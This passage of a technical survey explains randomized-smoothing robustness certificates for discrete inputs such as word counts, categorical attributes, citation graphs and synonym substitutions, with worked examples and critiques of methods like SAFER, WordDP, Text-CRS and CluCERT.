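1. Run the model on noisy copies of the input, sort the outputs into clusters and draw a box around most of each cluster.
2. Divide the whole output space into cells by assigning every point to its nearest box.
3. Use a fresh batch of runs to estimate the probability of each cell and each box, with exact binomial limits.
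4. Apply the classifier formula to find how far an attack of size r can change these probabilities.
5. For each cell, use the trimming argument to bound the probability that the trimmed average lies in the box, and weight it by the chance that the model picks that cell. Add up the results for the least favourable cell probabilities that sum to 1.

The total is the certified probability. With a single cell covering the whole output space, the method reduces to α-smoothing.

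On 200 cases from the left-turn dataset, Figueiredo and colleagues let a simulated car go ahead whenever the predicted probability that the other car would wait exceeded 95%. They counted a decision as risky if the other driver actually went too. The rate of risky decisions was 7.5% with plain averaging, 16.5% with α-smoothing and 2.5% with clustering. α-smoothing probably did worse than plain averaging because its trimming discards the less common behaviour first. In one batch of 100 simulated flights in the drone task, there were 36 crashes with the original controller, 41 with α-smoothing and 10 with clustering.

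The certificate covers a single control decision, not a whole flight, and it tends to loosen as the number of clusters grows. It also requires the cells to be the same at x and at every x'. A deployed system receives only the attacked input and would build its clusters from that, so the guarantee holds only if the designer fixes the cells beforehand.

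## Word-frequency vectors and categorical attributes

Models that predict ages, boxes or trajectories still take pixels or positions as input, and these tolerate a little Gaussian noise. With word counts and categories, the output can be an ordinary label, but the input needs a new distance and often a new kind of noise. Lecuyer and colleagues suggested applying the method to both types of input but did not work out the details. The two examples below do so by applying the formulas to hypothetical cases, not by experiment.

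### Counting words

A word-frequency vector, or bag of words, records how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs in a text. Inserting or deleting a word changes one count by 1, a distance of 1 in the 1-norm. Replacing a word lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, a distance of 2 in the 1-norm and √2 in the 2-norm. Reordering the words leaves the vector unchanged, so a model that takes only the counts as input is unaffected by reordering but cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

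Suppose a spam filter adds Laplace noise of scale 4 to every count, and for one message the average scores of its two labels are 0.95 and 0.05. Changing the counts by n in total then costs ε = n/4, with δ = 0. PixelDP's test requires

0.95 > e^(2ε) × 0.05

which holds for ε below 1.47, and so for n below 5.9. The certificate covers two replaced words or five inserted ones. A third replacement would bring n to 6.

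The test is stricter than it needs to be when there are only two labels, because scores that add up to 1 cannot always both change by the full factor e^ε. It is enough that the lower score stays below one half:

0.05 × e^ε < 0.5

This holds for ε below 2.30, so the same noise certifies four replaced words or nine inserted ones.

Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, 5.66, would give a radius of 9.3 in the 2-norm by the formula of Cohen and colleagues, if the top score were still 0.95. The number of word replacements this radius covers depends on how often the words repeat. It always covers six, because even swapping six copies of one word for six copies of another is a distance of only 8.5. If all the words involved are different, it covers 43. For a classifier, then, Gaussian noise is at least as good in this example.

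Many text models divide word counts by the length of the document. Replacing one word then changes the frequencies by a total of 0.01 in a 200-word message but 0.1 in a 20-word one, so the same noise protects short texts against fewer edits.

### Noise on ten thousand counts

The top score of 0.95 assumed in the example would be hard for a model to reach. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 200-word message has at least 9,800 counts of zero, and each of them receives noise too. Laplace noise of scale 4 has an average absolute value of 4, so the total noise has a 1-norm of about 40,000, compared with 200 for the message.

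A simple spam filter might give half the vocabulary a weight of +1, for spam, and the other half −1, then add up the weighted word counts. A message of 200 words that all have weight +1 scores 200. The noise in that score has a standard deviation of 566, so the filter returns the right label in only 64% of runs. For this message, the two-label calculation certifies the label against one inserted word, but not against even one replaced word.

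The remedy is to add the noise after a linear layer that condenses the counts into fewer numbers. The layer multiplies the count vector by a matrix with one column per word, so inserting a word adds that word's column to the output. The layer's sensitivity to changes in the counts, measured in the 1-norm, is therefore the size of its largest column, measured in the 1-norm for Laplace noise and in the 2-norm for Gaussian noise. Lecuyer and colleagues normalise the columns during training to keep this size fixed. With columns no larger than 1, noise of scale 4 still gives ε = 1/4 per inserted word, but it is added to perhaps 50 outputs instead of 10,000 counts.

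In the extreme case the layer has a single output, the sum of the words' weights, each between −1 and 1. A message that scores 200 practically never changes sign under the noise. A message that scores 9.2 keeps its sign in 95% of runs, and an attacker needs to insert ten words of weight −1 to reverse it. The two-label bound of nine insertions is exact for this model, while PixelDP's test certifies only five. A model this simple doesn't need noise, because the number of words needed to flip its sign can be calculated from its weights. The noise is useful when a large network follows the layer, because the guarantee also covers the network's output.

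Condensing the text can make each word's contribution small relative to the noise. If a word contributes equally to 50 outputs, a column limit of 1 in the 1-norm allows it only 0.02 on each, against noise of scale 4. With Gaussian noise, the limit is needed only in the 2-norm, which allows 0.14. The column limit also bounds every word replacement by the worst case, even though a replacement moves the output only by the difference between the two words' columns, which is small if the network has learned similar weights for them.

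### One-hot vectors and random flipping

The values of a categorical attribute such as marital status have no natural numerical coding. Coding single, married, divorced and widowed as 1 to 4 would put "widowed" three times as far from "single" as "married" is. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each category its own entry, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. Changing the category changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so any two categories are the same distance apart, which is 2 in the 1-norm, √2 in the 2-norm and 2 in the 0-norm. Counting the changed attributes is simpler, and gives the 0-norm distance between the records before encoding.

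Adding Laplace or Gaussian noise to a one-hot vector is valid, but the result is no longer a record with a category in each field. Random flipping keeps a category in every field. For example, if each attribute has 10 categories, an attribute keeps its category with probability 0.2 and switches to one of the other nine, chosen uniformly, with probability 0.8. Each of those nine therefore has probability 0.8/9, or about 0.089.

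This noise satisfies differential privacy with two different pairs of ε and δ. If an attacker changes one attribute, no noisy value becomes more than 0.2/0.089 = 2.25 times as likely, which gives ε = ln 2.25, or 0.81, with δ = 0. Alternatively, the probabilities before and after the attack differ only for the two categories involved, by 1/9 each, so the total variation distance is 1/9, which gives ε = 0 with δ = 1/9. If the attacker changes k attributes, ε is at most k × ln 2.25 in the first case and δ is at most k/9 in the second.

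The number of certified changes depends heavily on the method, even though the noise never changes. For two labels with scores of 0.95 and 0.05:

| Method | Condition | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP's test, δ = 0 | 0.95 > 2.25²ᵏ × 0.05 | 1 |
| Two-label bound, δ = 0 | 0.05 × 2.25ᵏ < 0.5 | 2 |
| PixelDP's test, ε = 0 | 0.95 > 0.05 + 2k/9 | 4 |
| Best possible certificate | see below | 15 |

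A positive δ helps here because the scores cannot exceed 1. For a real-valued prediction, δ = 0 can give a tighter limit. Suppose a model predicts a price between 0 and 1,000,000 from the same attributes, and its average output is 30,000. With δ = 0, changing one attribute can raise the average to at most 67,500. With ε = 0, the limit is 141,111 because δ multiplies the whole output range.

The top score of 0.95 is again optimistic. Flipping each attribute with probability 0.8 leaves only four of 20 unchanged on average, so the model must recognise a record from a fifth of its fields.

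### Filling regions in order

The last row of the table uses a method from *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* by Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019). Like Cohen and colleagues, they look for the worst base classifier compatible with the observed votes. Categorical data allow only finitely many noisy records, so this classifier can be found by sorting them.

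Every noisy record has a likelihood ratio, its probability when the original is x divided by its probability when the original is x'. All records with the same ratio form a region. With one changed attribute there are three:

| Noisy value of the changed attribute | Probability from x | Probability from x' | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original category | 20.0% | 8.9% | 2.25 |
| Any of the other eight | 71.1% | 71.1% | 1 |
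| The attacker's category | 8.9% | 20.0% | 0.44 |

The worst-case classifier returns the top label for 95% of the noisy versions of x and for as few as possible of those of x'. It assigns the label to regions in decreasing order of ratio until it reaches 95%. Here the first two regions account for 91.1%, and the remaining 3.9 points come from the third. The label's share around x' is then 8.9 + 71.1 + 3.9 × 2.25, or about 88.8%. No classifier with a score of 95% at x can score lower at x'. With ε = 0, the lower bound would have been 83.9%.

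The difference grows with the number of changes. After 15 changed attributes the top label still has at least 50.4% of the votes, and after 16 its share can drop to 48.3%. The simpler methods certify far fewer changes because they assume that each further change has its full worst-case effect, although no set of noisy records can be the worst case for the ratio and the total variation distance at once.

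Lee and colleagues compared random flipping with Gaussian noise on MNIST digits reduced to black and white. Changing r pixels in such an image moves it a distance of √r in the 2-norm, so the Gaussian formula also certifies a number of changed pixels. Adding Gaussian noise and then rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 is equivalent to random flipping, and with σ = 0.5 each pixel flips with probability 15.9%. At a top score of 0.95, the Gaussian radius is 0.82. A single changed pixel is a distance of 1, so the Gaussian formula certifies no changes, while the region-based certificate for random flipping certifies one. The Gaussian formula is weaker because it must also hold for classifiers that use the pixel values before rounding.

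The table gives the share of test digits both correct and certified.

| Noise | Certificate | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 7 pixels | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | Regions | 92.1% | 53.9% | 35.7% | 9.7% | 3.46 |
| Flipping | Gaussian formula | 83.0% | 27.2% | 2.1% | 0% | 1.80 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian formula | 88.4% | 46.4% | 7.8% | 0% | 2.38 |

On ImageNet, with 256 levels per colour value, flipping certified 53.8% of images against one changed value, and Gaussian noise certified 37.2%. Against seven changed values, the rates were 17.6% for flipping and 13.8% for Gaussian noise.

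Again, "best possible" means the best that can be proved from the votes alone. Lee and colleagues tried every change of one or two pixels on the MNIST digits and found true robust accuracies of 95.4% and 92.6%. The certificate gave 92.1% and 77.4%, so it was already well below the true accuracy at two pixels. Using more information about the model gives better results, and for decision trees that use each feature at most once, they could compute the exact worst case. They applied this to molecules described by 1,024 yes-or-no features, each marking the presence of a chemical substructure. Changing one feature could push an ordinary tree's prediction from one extreme to the other, while the smoothed tree was consistently more robust. For one changed feature, the general certificate differed from the smoothed tree's exact worst-case probability by 0.36 on average.

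The other drawback was the amount of computation. Lee and colleagues grouped noisy inputs by how many entries differ from x and how many from x', which gives up to (d + 1)² regions for d entries. On ImageNet the calculation took about four days for each flipping probability and radius, though the results could be reused for every image and model.

### Different noise for zeros and ones

Most of those regions are unnecessary. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) shows that where x and x' agree, the noise has the same distribution for both, so those entries cancel out of the likelihood ratio. For categories with a single flipping probability, the ratio depends on how many changed entries show the original value minus how many show the attacker's. With r changes, that difference runs from −r to r, which makes 2r + 1 regions. The 15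 changes in the example need 31 regions, regardless of how many attributes the record has. On ImageNet, this method reproduced the certified accuracies of Lee and colleagues in 2.5 milliseconds instead of four days. The looser f-divergence certificate of Dvijotham and colleagues took 28 milliseconds and certified only 36% of images against one change, compared with 54% for this method.

Random flipping has the same flaw as Laplace noise on a large vocabulary, so speed alone would not have made the method useful for text. Bojchevski and colleagues tested it on Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 scientific papers. The task is to predict each paper's topic from the words in its abstract and the papers it is linked to. Each paper has 2,879 entries, one per vocabulary word, set to 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Only 1.8% of the entries are 1, or about 51 words per paper. Flipping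 each entry with probability 0.1 removes about five of those words and adds about 283 that the abstract doesn't contain.

One solution is to flip ones and zeros at different rates. A one becomes a zero with probability p₋, and a zero becomes a one with probability p₊. With p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01, the noise removes about 30 of a document's 51 words but adds only 28. The certificate has separate radii for words the attacker adds and words the attacker deletes. For *a* additions and *d* deletions, it uses *a* + *d* + 1 regions, one for each possible number of changed entries that the noise flips.

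The table shows the average certified radius for papers classified by a graph neural network, a model that combines each paper's words with those of its neighbours.

| p₊ | p₋ | Deleted words | Added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The highest single rate that kept accuracy reasonable was 0.1, so separate rates improved both radii. In the attribute tests on Cora-ML, accuracy varied by at most 2% across the noise settings compared. Some noise raised accuracy, probably because deleting random words during training keeps the model from relying on a few of them.

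The last row shows how lopsided the protection can become. When p₊ = 0, the noise can delete words but never add any. If an attacker deletes d words, the noisy versions of the attacked paper are ones that the original could also have produced, with probability 0.8ᵈ of losing the same words by chance. The prediction is safe if

(1 − pA) / 0.8ᵈ < 0.5

where pA is the top label's score. At pA = 0.95 this holds for up to ten deletions. If the attacker adds a words, however, the noise must delete all of them before the input looks like anything the original could have produced. The condition is then

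pA × 0.8ᵃ > 0.5

which allows only two additions at pA = 0.95 and never more than three, however confident the model is. Designers who expect attackers to add words therefore need a positive p₊, despite the false words it introduces.

### Links between documents

The links in a citation network also form a yes-or-no table, with one entry for each pair of papers. This table is far sparser than the word table, and in Cora-ML only 0.1% of the possible links exist. Flipping each entry with probability 0.01 would add about 28 random links per paper, while the average paper has six real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues could certify robustness to some changes to the links, but added links were the hardest to certify against, since a few links to papers on another topic can outweigh six real ones. They conclude that none of the graph models they tested is really robust.

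Later work improved the trade-off by spending the noise more selectively. An attacker on a social network usually controls a few accounts, not all of them. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, therefore choose each node with probability p and add noise only to the chosen ones. The model also receives a list of which nodes were chosen. If the attacker has changed r nodes, all of them receive noise with probability pʳ. In every other case the proof assumes the worst and gives up the vote. Within the remaining share pʳ, the existing certificate for the noise applies, with the top score reduced to

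(pA − (1 − pʳ)) / pʳ

The resulting worst-case score, multiplied by pʳ, must exceed one half. On Cora-ML, a good choice was p = 0.81. For one attacked node and pA = 0.95, the worst-case score is then 0.94, which is above the required 0.5/0.81 ≈ 0.62. With this p, the method cannot certify robustness against attacks on more than three nodes, because 0.81⁴ is less than one half. Within that limit, Scholten and colleagues found better combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy than with noise on every node, especially when the attacker could delete up to 40 words from a single node.

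A classifier on a citation network also makes many predictions from one shared input. Certifying each paper separately assumes that the attacker can spend the whole budget on every paper at once. Suppose two papers in distant parts of the network can each withstand four changes nearby, and the attacker may make eight. Separate certificates protect neither paper, yet changing both predictions would take at least ten changes. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) adds little noise to the parts of the input that matter most for a given prediction and more noise elsewhere. Each certificate then weights changes by the part of the input they affect, and an optimisation program finds the largest number of predictions that one budget could overturn. The gain depends on predictions relying on different parts of the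 input, because an attacker doesn't have to divide the budget if they all rely on the same few nodes.

By 2026 the best results came from repairing the noisy graph before classifying it. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a link-adding rate of just 0.1 pushes accuracy below 50% with the method of Bojchevski and colleagues. The AuditVotes system removes links between papers whose words have little in common, then restores links that seem to be missing. It also discards votes in which the classifier has low confidence. The repair needs no new proof because it uses only the noisy graph and the papers' words, and the attacker is assumed not to change the words. Lai and colleagues supply the new proof needed for discarding votes.

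On Citeseer, another citation network, they certified predictions against up to 20 added links. The original method had 14.7% accuracy on the clean graph and the same certified accuracy, which suggests that the model gave nearly every paper the same label. Repairing the links raised clean accuracy to 70.9%, and adding the vote filter brought certified accuracy to 72.6%, with less than 1% more computing time. The improvement depends on the words being genuine. An attacker who can edit both the words and the links could make false links look plausible, and the certificate does not cover that.

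### Tables with numbers and categories

Most tables contain both numerical and categorical columns. A loan application might list income and age next to occupation and marital status, and an attacker can change all of them. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a Gaussian-noise certificate for the numbers and a random-flipping certificate for the categories cannot simply be combined, because each uses the full margin between the top label's score and 50%. In the earlier example, with a top score of 0.95, random flipping certifies 15 changed categories and Gaussian noise certifies a numerical change of 1.64σ. But after 15 changed categories the top label may have only 50.4% of the votes, so even a small change to the numbers could alter the prediction.

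Delattre and colleagues compute a joint certificate instead. Each noisy record now has two likelihood ratios, one for its categories and one for its numbers, and their product determines the order in which the worst-case classifier fills the space. For a given set of changed categories and a numerical change of size r, the share of noisy records with a product of at most t is

F(t) = Σ P(z) × Φ( r/(2σ) + σ(ln t − ln γ(z))/r )

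The sum runs over all noisy category values z. P(z) is the probability of z under the original record, and γ(z) is its probability under the attacked record divided by P(z). A simple search finds the t at which F(t) equals the top score, and the same records' probability after the attack gives the new worst-case score. This step is easier than with categories alone because the Gaussian noise on the numerical attributes spreads the ratios over a continuous range, so no region has to be split. The hard part is searching over the possible category changes, since the certificate must hold for the worst of them.

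For each number of changed categories, the method gives the largest numerical change that is still safe, so the guarantees form a frontier rather than a single radius. Delattre and colleagues tested the method on a table with mixed columns and on pairs of text and images.

Some applied work still adds continuous noise to discrete features. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies models that detect attacks from records of network traffic, which contain counts and yes-or-no flags. It adds continuous noise with σ = 0.25 to both. This does little harm for the counts, because one unit is at most 0.0001 after rescaling. The largest certified radius, 0.15, therefore allows a single count to change by 1,500 units or more. Flipping a flag changes it by 1, which exceeds that radius, so the certificate offers no protection against an attacker who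 flips one. The paper nevertheless describes the certificate as conservative for flags, because no attacker within the radius can flip one. It leaves noise designed for discrete features to future work.

It also tested XGBoost and LightGBM, two methods that combine many decision trees and are widely used for tabular data. Without training on noisy data, these models were unstable under any input noise, and the certification procedure mostly abstained. A decision tree splits each column at sharp thresholds, so a little noise can send a record down a different branch. For such models, whether the developer can retrain them with the noise matters more than the choice of certificate.

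## Word substitution: noise drawn from lists of synonyms

Random flipping keeps a valid category in every field, but it suits attributes with ten possible values better than words, which have tens of thousands. Most random replacements for "good" would turn a sentence into nonsense. Adding numeric noise to a word's position in the vocabulary doesn't work either, because nearby positions can hold unrelated words. Certificates for text therefore use a list of allowed substitutes for each word, usually its synonyms. The noise draws replacements from these lists, and the guarantee assumes that the attacker does too. The size of an attack is the number of words it replaces, which is the 0-norm.

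Substitutions that look harmless can change a model's prediction. In an example from Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, a model rates "The tenderness of the piece is still intact" as positive, but switches to negative when "untouched" replaces "intact". On IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, the language model BERT is right 91% of the time. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) reports that the TextFooler attack, which replaces the most influential words with near-synonyms, cuts this to 20.1%. Checking every combination of synonyms is impossible, since a text with 50 replaceable words and four substitutes for each has about 10³⁵ variants.

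### How far two lists overlap

SAFER uses two lists for each word. One contains the close synonyms an attacker can substitute, and the other contains up to 100 words used as noise. Both lists come from word embeddings, which are numerical representations learned from large amounts of text so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. In each noisy run, SAFER replaces every word independently with one drawn uniformly from its noise list, which includes the word itself. The smoothed model returns the most common label across these runs.

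Suppose the noise lists for two synonyms are:

- good: good, great, nice, fine, decent
- decent: decent, nice, fine, good, adequate

Four of the five words appear in both lists. If an attacker replaces "good" with "decent", the noise still produces each shared word with probability 0.2. The remaining probability of 0.2 moves from "great" to "adequate". The total variation distance is therefore 0.2, which gives ε = 0 and δ = 0.2.

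For k substitutions the overlaps multiply:

δ = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k

Here q is the smallest overlap between a word's noise list and that of any of its substitutes, and the formula uses the k words with the least overlap. The prediction is safe if the top label's score exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2δ, which is PixelDP's test with ε = 0. For example, if there are two labels, the top one scores 0.95, and every overlap is 0.8, then two substitutions lower that score to 0.59 at worst. Three could lower it to 0.46, so the certificate covers two substitutions.

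With random flipping, the test with ε = 0 fell far short of the best possible certificate. Ye and colleagues prove that with SAFER's noise, the same test gives the best bound that follows from the two scores alone. A noisy sentence is either equally likely before and after the attack or impossible in one of the two cases. Sorting the sentences by likelihood ratio, as Lee and colleagues do, therefore gives the same bound as the total variation distance.

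SAFER's experiments let the attacker replace every word at once. With 50 replaceable words and a top score of 0.95, the overlaps would have to average 98.8% for a prediction to be certified. SAFER can reach such values because it links words through chains of synonyms and, if a linked group has no more than 100 words, gives every word in it the whole group as its noise list. Replacing one member of such a group with another leaves the noise unchanged, so only words in larger groups add to δ.

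The maximum length of the noise list therefore controls the trade-off, as results for a small convolutional network on IMDB show.

| Maximum list length | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

With 1,000 words per list, the certificate requires almost no margin, but the noise destroys much of the meaning. With 100 words per list, SAFER slightly outperformed the best earlier certified method, which traces the range of possible values through the network and reached 79.7%. The earlier method does not work with BERT, but SAFER does because it needs only the model's answers, and it certified 87.4% of reviews with BERT. On Amazon product reviews with five possible labels, SAFER certified only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for the earlier method.

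### The exponential mechanism

When two words have different synonym lists, no finite ε describes SAFER's noise, because SAFER can replace "good" with "great" but can never replace "decent" with "great". *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) introduces WordDP, which aims for a guarantee with δ = 0. WordDP uses the exponential mechanism, a standard privacy tool for choosing one item from a set when adding noise to the items makes no sense.

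The mechanism needs a utility function u(x, z), which rates how suitable candidate z is for input x. It then picks z with a probability proportional to

exp( ε u(x, z) / (2Δu) )

The sensitivity Δu is the largest change in any candidate's utility when x changes to a neighbouring x'. Replacing x with x' therefore changes the expression above by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The mechanism divides each of these values by their sum to get probabilities, and the sum also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). So no candidate becomes more than e^ε times as likely, and the mechanism is (ε, 0)-differentially private.

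In WordDP, the candidates are sentences made by replacing words with synonyms. With f(x) as the base model's list of label scores, the utility is

u(x, z) = exp(−‖f(z) − f(x)‖₁)

It is highest for sentences that the model scores the same way as the input. The smoothed model averages the scores of the sampled sentences. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so PixelDP's test for δ = 0 applies, and the top score must exceed e^(2ε) times the runner-up's.

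In this example, only one word of a review can change, that word has three candidates, and ε = 1. The table uses the published sensitivity, 1 − 1/e (about 0.63).

| Word in the sampled sentence | Positive score | Probability if the input has "good" | Probability if the input has "decent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.90 | 39% | 28% |
| great | 0.95 | 36% | 28% |
| decent | 0.50 | 25% | 44% |

Replacing "good" with "decent" lowers the base model's score from 0.90 to 0.50, but the smoothed score falls only from 0.82 to 0.74. Sampling the three words uniformly would give 0.78 for either input, so the attack would have no effect. When synonyms share one list, the exponential mechanism is therefore less robust than uniform sampling, but it keeps the smoothed score closer to the base model's.

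One of the two gaps in the published proof is that Wang and colleagues assume the 1-norm distance between two lists of scores is at most 1. It reaches 2 when the model moves from complete confidence in one label to complete confidence in another. The correct sensitivity is 1 − 1/e², or about 0.86, which makes the true ε 1.37 times the stated one. At a stated ε of 1, the top score must therefore be 15.4 times the second-highest score, not 7.4 times. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 pass the published test but should fail, because their ratio is only 9.

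A larger ε fixes this error, but the choice of candidates is a more serious problem. The exponential mechanism requires the same candidates for x and x', whereas WordDP uses the sentences within L substitutions of the input it receives, which change after an attack. In a 200-word review with L = 20, a random candidate for the original review changes 20 words that mostly differ from the 20 the attacker changed, so it is nearly always more than 20 substitutions away from the attacked review. The proof works if L covers every replaceable word, because both inputs then have the same candidates.

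### Sampling without the full list

The ideal mechanism also requires far too much computation, because finding the probability of even one sentence means running the model on every candidate and adding up their values. With 50 replaceable words, that could take 10³⁵ runs. WordDP instead samples n sentences uniformly and weights each one's label scores by its unnormalised value before adding them up. The missing sum would divide every label's total by the same number, so leaving it out does not affect which label wins or by what ratio. The procedure takes n + 1 runs, including one on the input itself.

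The weights also increase the Monte Carlo error. The published margin uses Hoeffding's inequality for values no larger than 1, but the weights reach 2.2 at ε = 1, so the margin is less than half as wide as it should be.

Wang and colleagues tested WordDP on IMDB and on AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, using a small recurrent network. They plot certified accuracy as a curve for each L instead of listing values. On IMDB, certified accuracy falls to nearly zero around ε = 1.5, where certification requires the top score to be 20 times the runner-up's. On AG News, it is usually higher for a larger L, although a larger L allows stronger attacks. L does not appear in the certification test, and a larger L adds more random substitutions.

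Another of their measurements casts doubt on the certificates. They attacked the test texts with substitutions from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and measured accuracy on the attacked versions of certified texts. If the certificates held, this accuracy should have been close to WordDP's accuracy on clean texts, which was nearly 100%. The best results were 97.2% on IMDB and 71.9% on AG News, so more than a quarter of the certified news articles got a wrong label after the attack. This may be because some of the attacker's words were missing from WordDP's lists, or because of the gaps in the proof.

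Certifying one text took 6.25 seconds on IMDB and 3.21 seconds on AG News, compared with 230 and 97 seconds for SAFER. According to the paper, SAFER is slow because it computes the overlaps between synonym lists. But these overlaps depend only on the vocabulary, so computing them once in advance would probably remove much of the thirtyfold speed advantage.

### Separate noise for each kind of edit

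Attackers can also reorder, insert and delete words. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, cover all four operations by adding noise after the words have become embeddings. A text is then a table of numbers with one row per word, and every edit changes the rows, their order or both. Each operation gets its own noise:

- **Substitution.** The noise ranks a word's synonyms by similarity and picks closer ones more often. The distance is the total number of ranks moved, so replacing "good" with its closest synonym counts as 1 and with its fourth closest as 4.
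- **Reordering.** The noise shuffles the words within groups or across the whole text. The distance is the sum of the changes in position.
- **Insertion.** The noise shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings. The distance is the 2-norm in the embedding space.
- **Deletion.** The noise shuffles the text and blanks out each word with a fixed probability. The distance is the number of deleted words.

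For substitution, the noise makes each further rank less likely by a factor of e^ε. With scores T and R for the top two labels, the certified radius is the larger of

ln(T/R) / (2ε) and −ln(1 − T + R) / ε

These are PixelDP's test with δ = 0 and the stricter accounting that gave more certified changes for word counts with two labels. With ε = 0.1 and scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the radius is 23, which allows 23 words to change to their closest synonym or five to their fourth closest. The proof assumes that all synonyms lie on a single line, so that moving two ranks and then three is the same as moving five. Real lists may not fit on a line, and the formula is not proved for those that don't. For example, the closest synonym of "excellent" may not be among the synonyms of "good".

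Shuffling the whole text makes reordering attacks ineffective, because every order of the same words produces the same noisy texts. It also handles insertions, which push all later words one place along and so appear to change most of the text. Zhang and colleagues treat an insertion as a replacement of the last row followed by a reordering, so only the replaced row matters after the shuffle.

The remaining guarantee against insertions is narrow. It usually doesn't cover the insertion of an arbitrary word, because most words lie far apart in the embedding space. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between words and their closest neighbours. With BERT, a radius of 2 covered about 53% of random choices among a word's five nearest neighbours, but only 11% among its 50 nearest.

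The table shows certified accuracy with BERT at the lowest noise level, based on 500 texts from each dataset.

| Dataset | SAFER, substitution | Text-CRS, substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon | 90.2% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| IMDB | 86.4% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

None of these figures is for a particular attack size, and certified accuracy falls as the required radius grows. Text-CRS did better than SAFER in 17 of 18 combinations of dataset, model and noise level. The high values for reordering suggest that these tasks depend little on word order.

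The paper also reports that Text-CRS averages 81.7% certified accuracy on texts altered by five published attacks, 64 points above SAFER. Most of that gap is because SAFER can't certify against the four attacks that do more than substitute words, so it is scored 0% on them. On TextFooler, the only attack both methods can certify against, Text-CRS averages 88.0% and SAFER 86.5%. SAFER still classified many of the other attacked texts correctly, though without a guarantee. If correct classifications count without a guarantee, Text-CRS leads by 5.5 points.

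### Synonyms for a model behind an interface

Adding noise to embeddings requires access to the model's inside, which companies that sell access to language models rarely allow. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, return to replacing whole words, so that the method only needs to send texts to the model and read the answers. It has four steps:

1. Ask a language model which words matter most and discard the rest.
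2. Make 1,000 altered copies. Each copy keeps a random subset of the remaining words and replaces the others with synonyms from WordNet and similar sources.
3. Group the copies by meaning, using embeddings of whole sentences, and keep only the largest group.
4. Let the model answer each remaining copy, take a majority vote and compute how many substitutions it can withstand.

The certificate depends on the probability that a copy keeps at least one of the attacker's words. If it keeps none, the proof assumes that the copies of the original and attacked texts are identical. The tests used GPT-3.5, an older language model, on film-review sentences (SST-2), AG News and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives the average number of substitutions certified. RanMASK, the method of Zeng and colleagues, hides words without replacing them, and SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill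 the gaps.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, because looking up a synonym is much cheaper than generating one.

These radii are unproven estimates. If an attacker replaces "thoughtful" with "polite" and a copy replaces that word again, CluCERT looks up synonyms of "polite". Copies of the original and attacked texts can therefore differ even when none of the attacker's words remain, and a proof would need SAFER's overlaps to account for this. The filter also depends on the attacker's words because it compares each copy with the input before noise is added, so the post-processing guarantee no longer applies. Finally, the certificate covers only changes to the shortened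 text, but an attacker changes the full text and might influence which words the first step discards.

The bound multiplies the chance of keeping an attacked word by γ, the worst-case probability that the answer then changes. CluCERT also approximates γ by the top label's score on the clean text, following a similar shortcut in RanMASK. Zeng and colleagues tested the RanMASK version on randomly chosen words and found it very accurate, but an attacker would choose the words that most affect the answer.

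### Words outside the list and changes of meaning

Even a correct proof covers only attacks that use the listed synonyms. Zeng and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that attackers will use only those synonyms. A defender cannot list in advance every substitute that an attack might use. TextFooler considers up to 50 per word, BERT-Attack generates them for each sentence with a language model, and DeepWordBug misspells words.

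Zeng and colleagues ran all three attacks against SAFER on AG News. TextFooler used the same synonym table as SAFER, but the other two were not limited to it.

| Model | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without a defence | 5.6% | 16.3% | 16.6% |
| SAFER, majority vote | 78.6% | 63.4% | 78.4% |
| SAFER, average of raw scores | 26.1% | 29.0% | 31.9% |

With a majority vote, SAFER's apparent robustness to substitutions outside its synonym lists may largely reflect the attacks' failure to find effective word changes. These attacks change one word at a time and use drops in the score to choose changes, but SAFER's votes are so nearly unanimous that a single change often has no visible effect. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the raw scores instead, the effects of single changes became visible and accuracy under attack collapsed.

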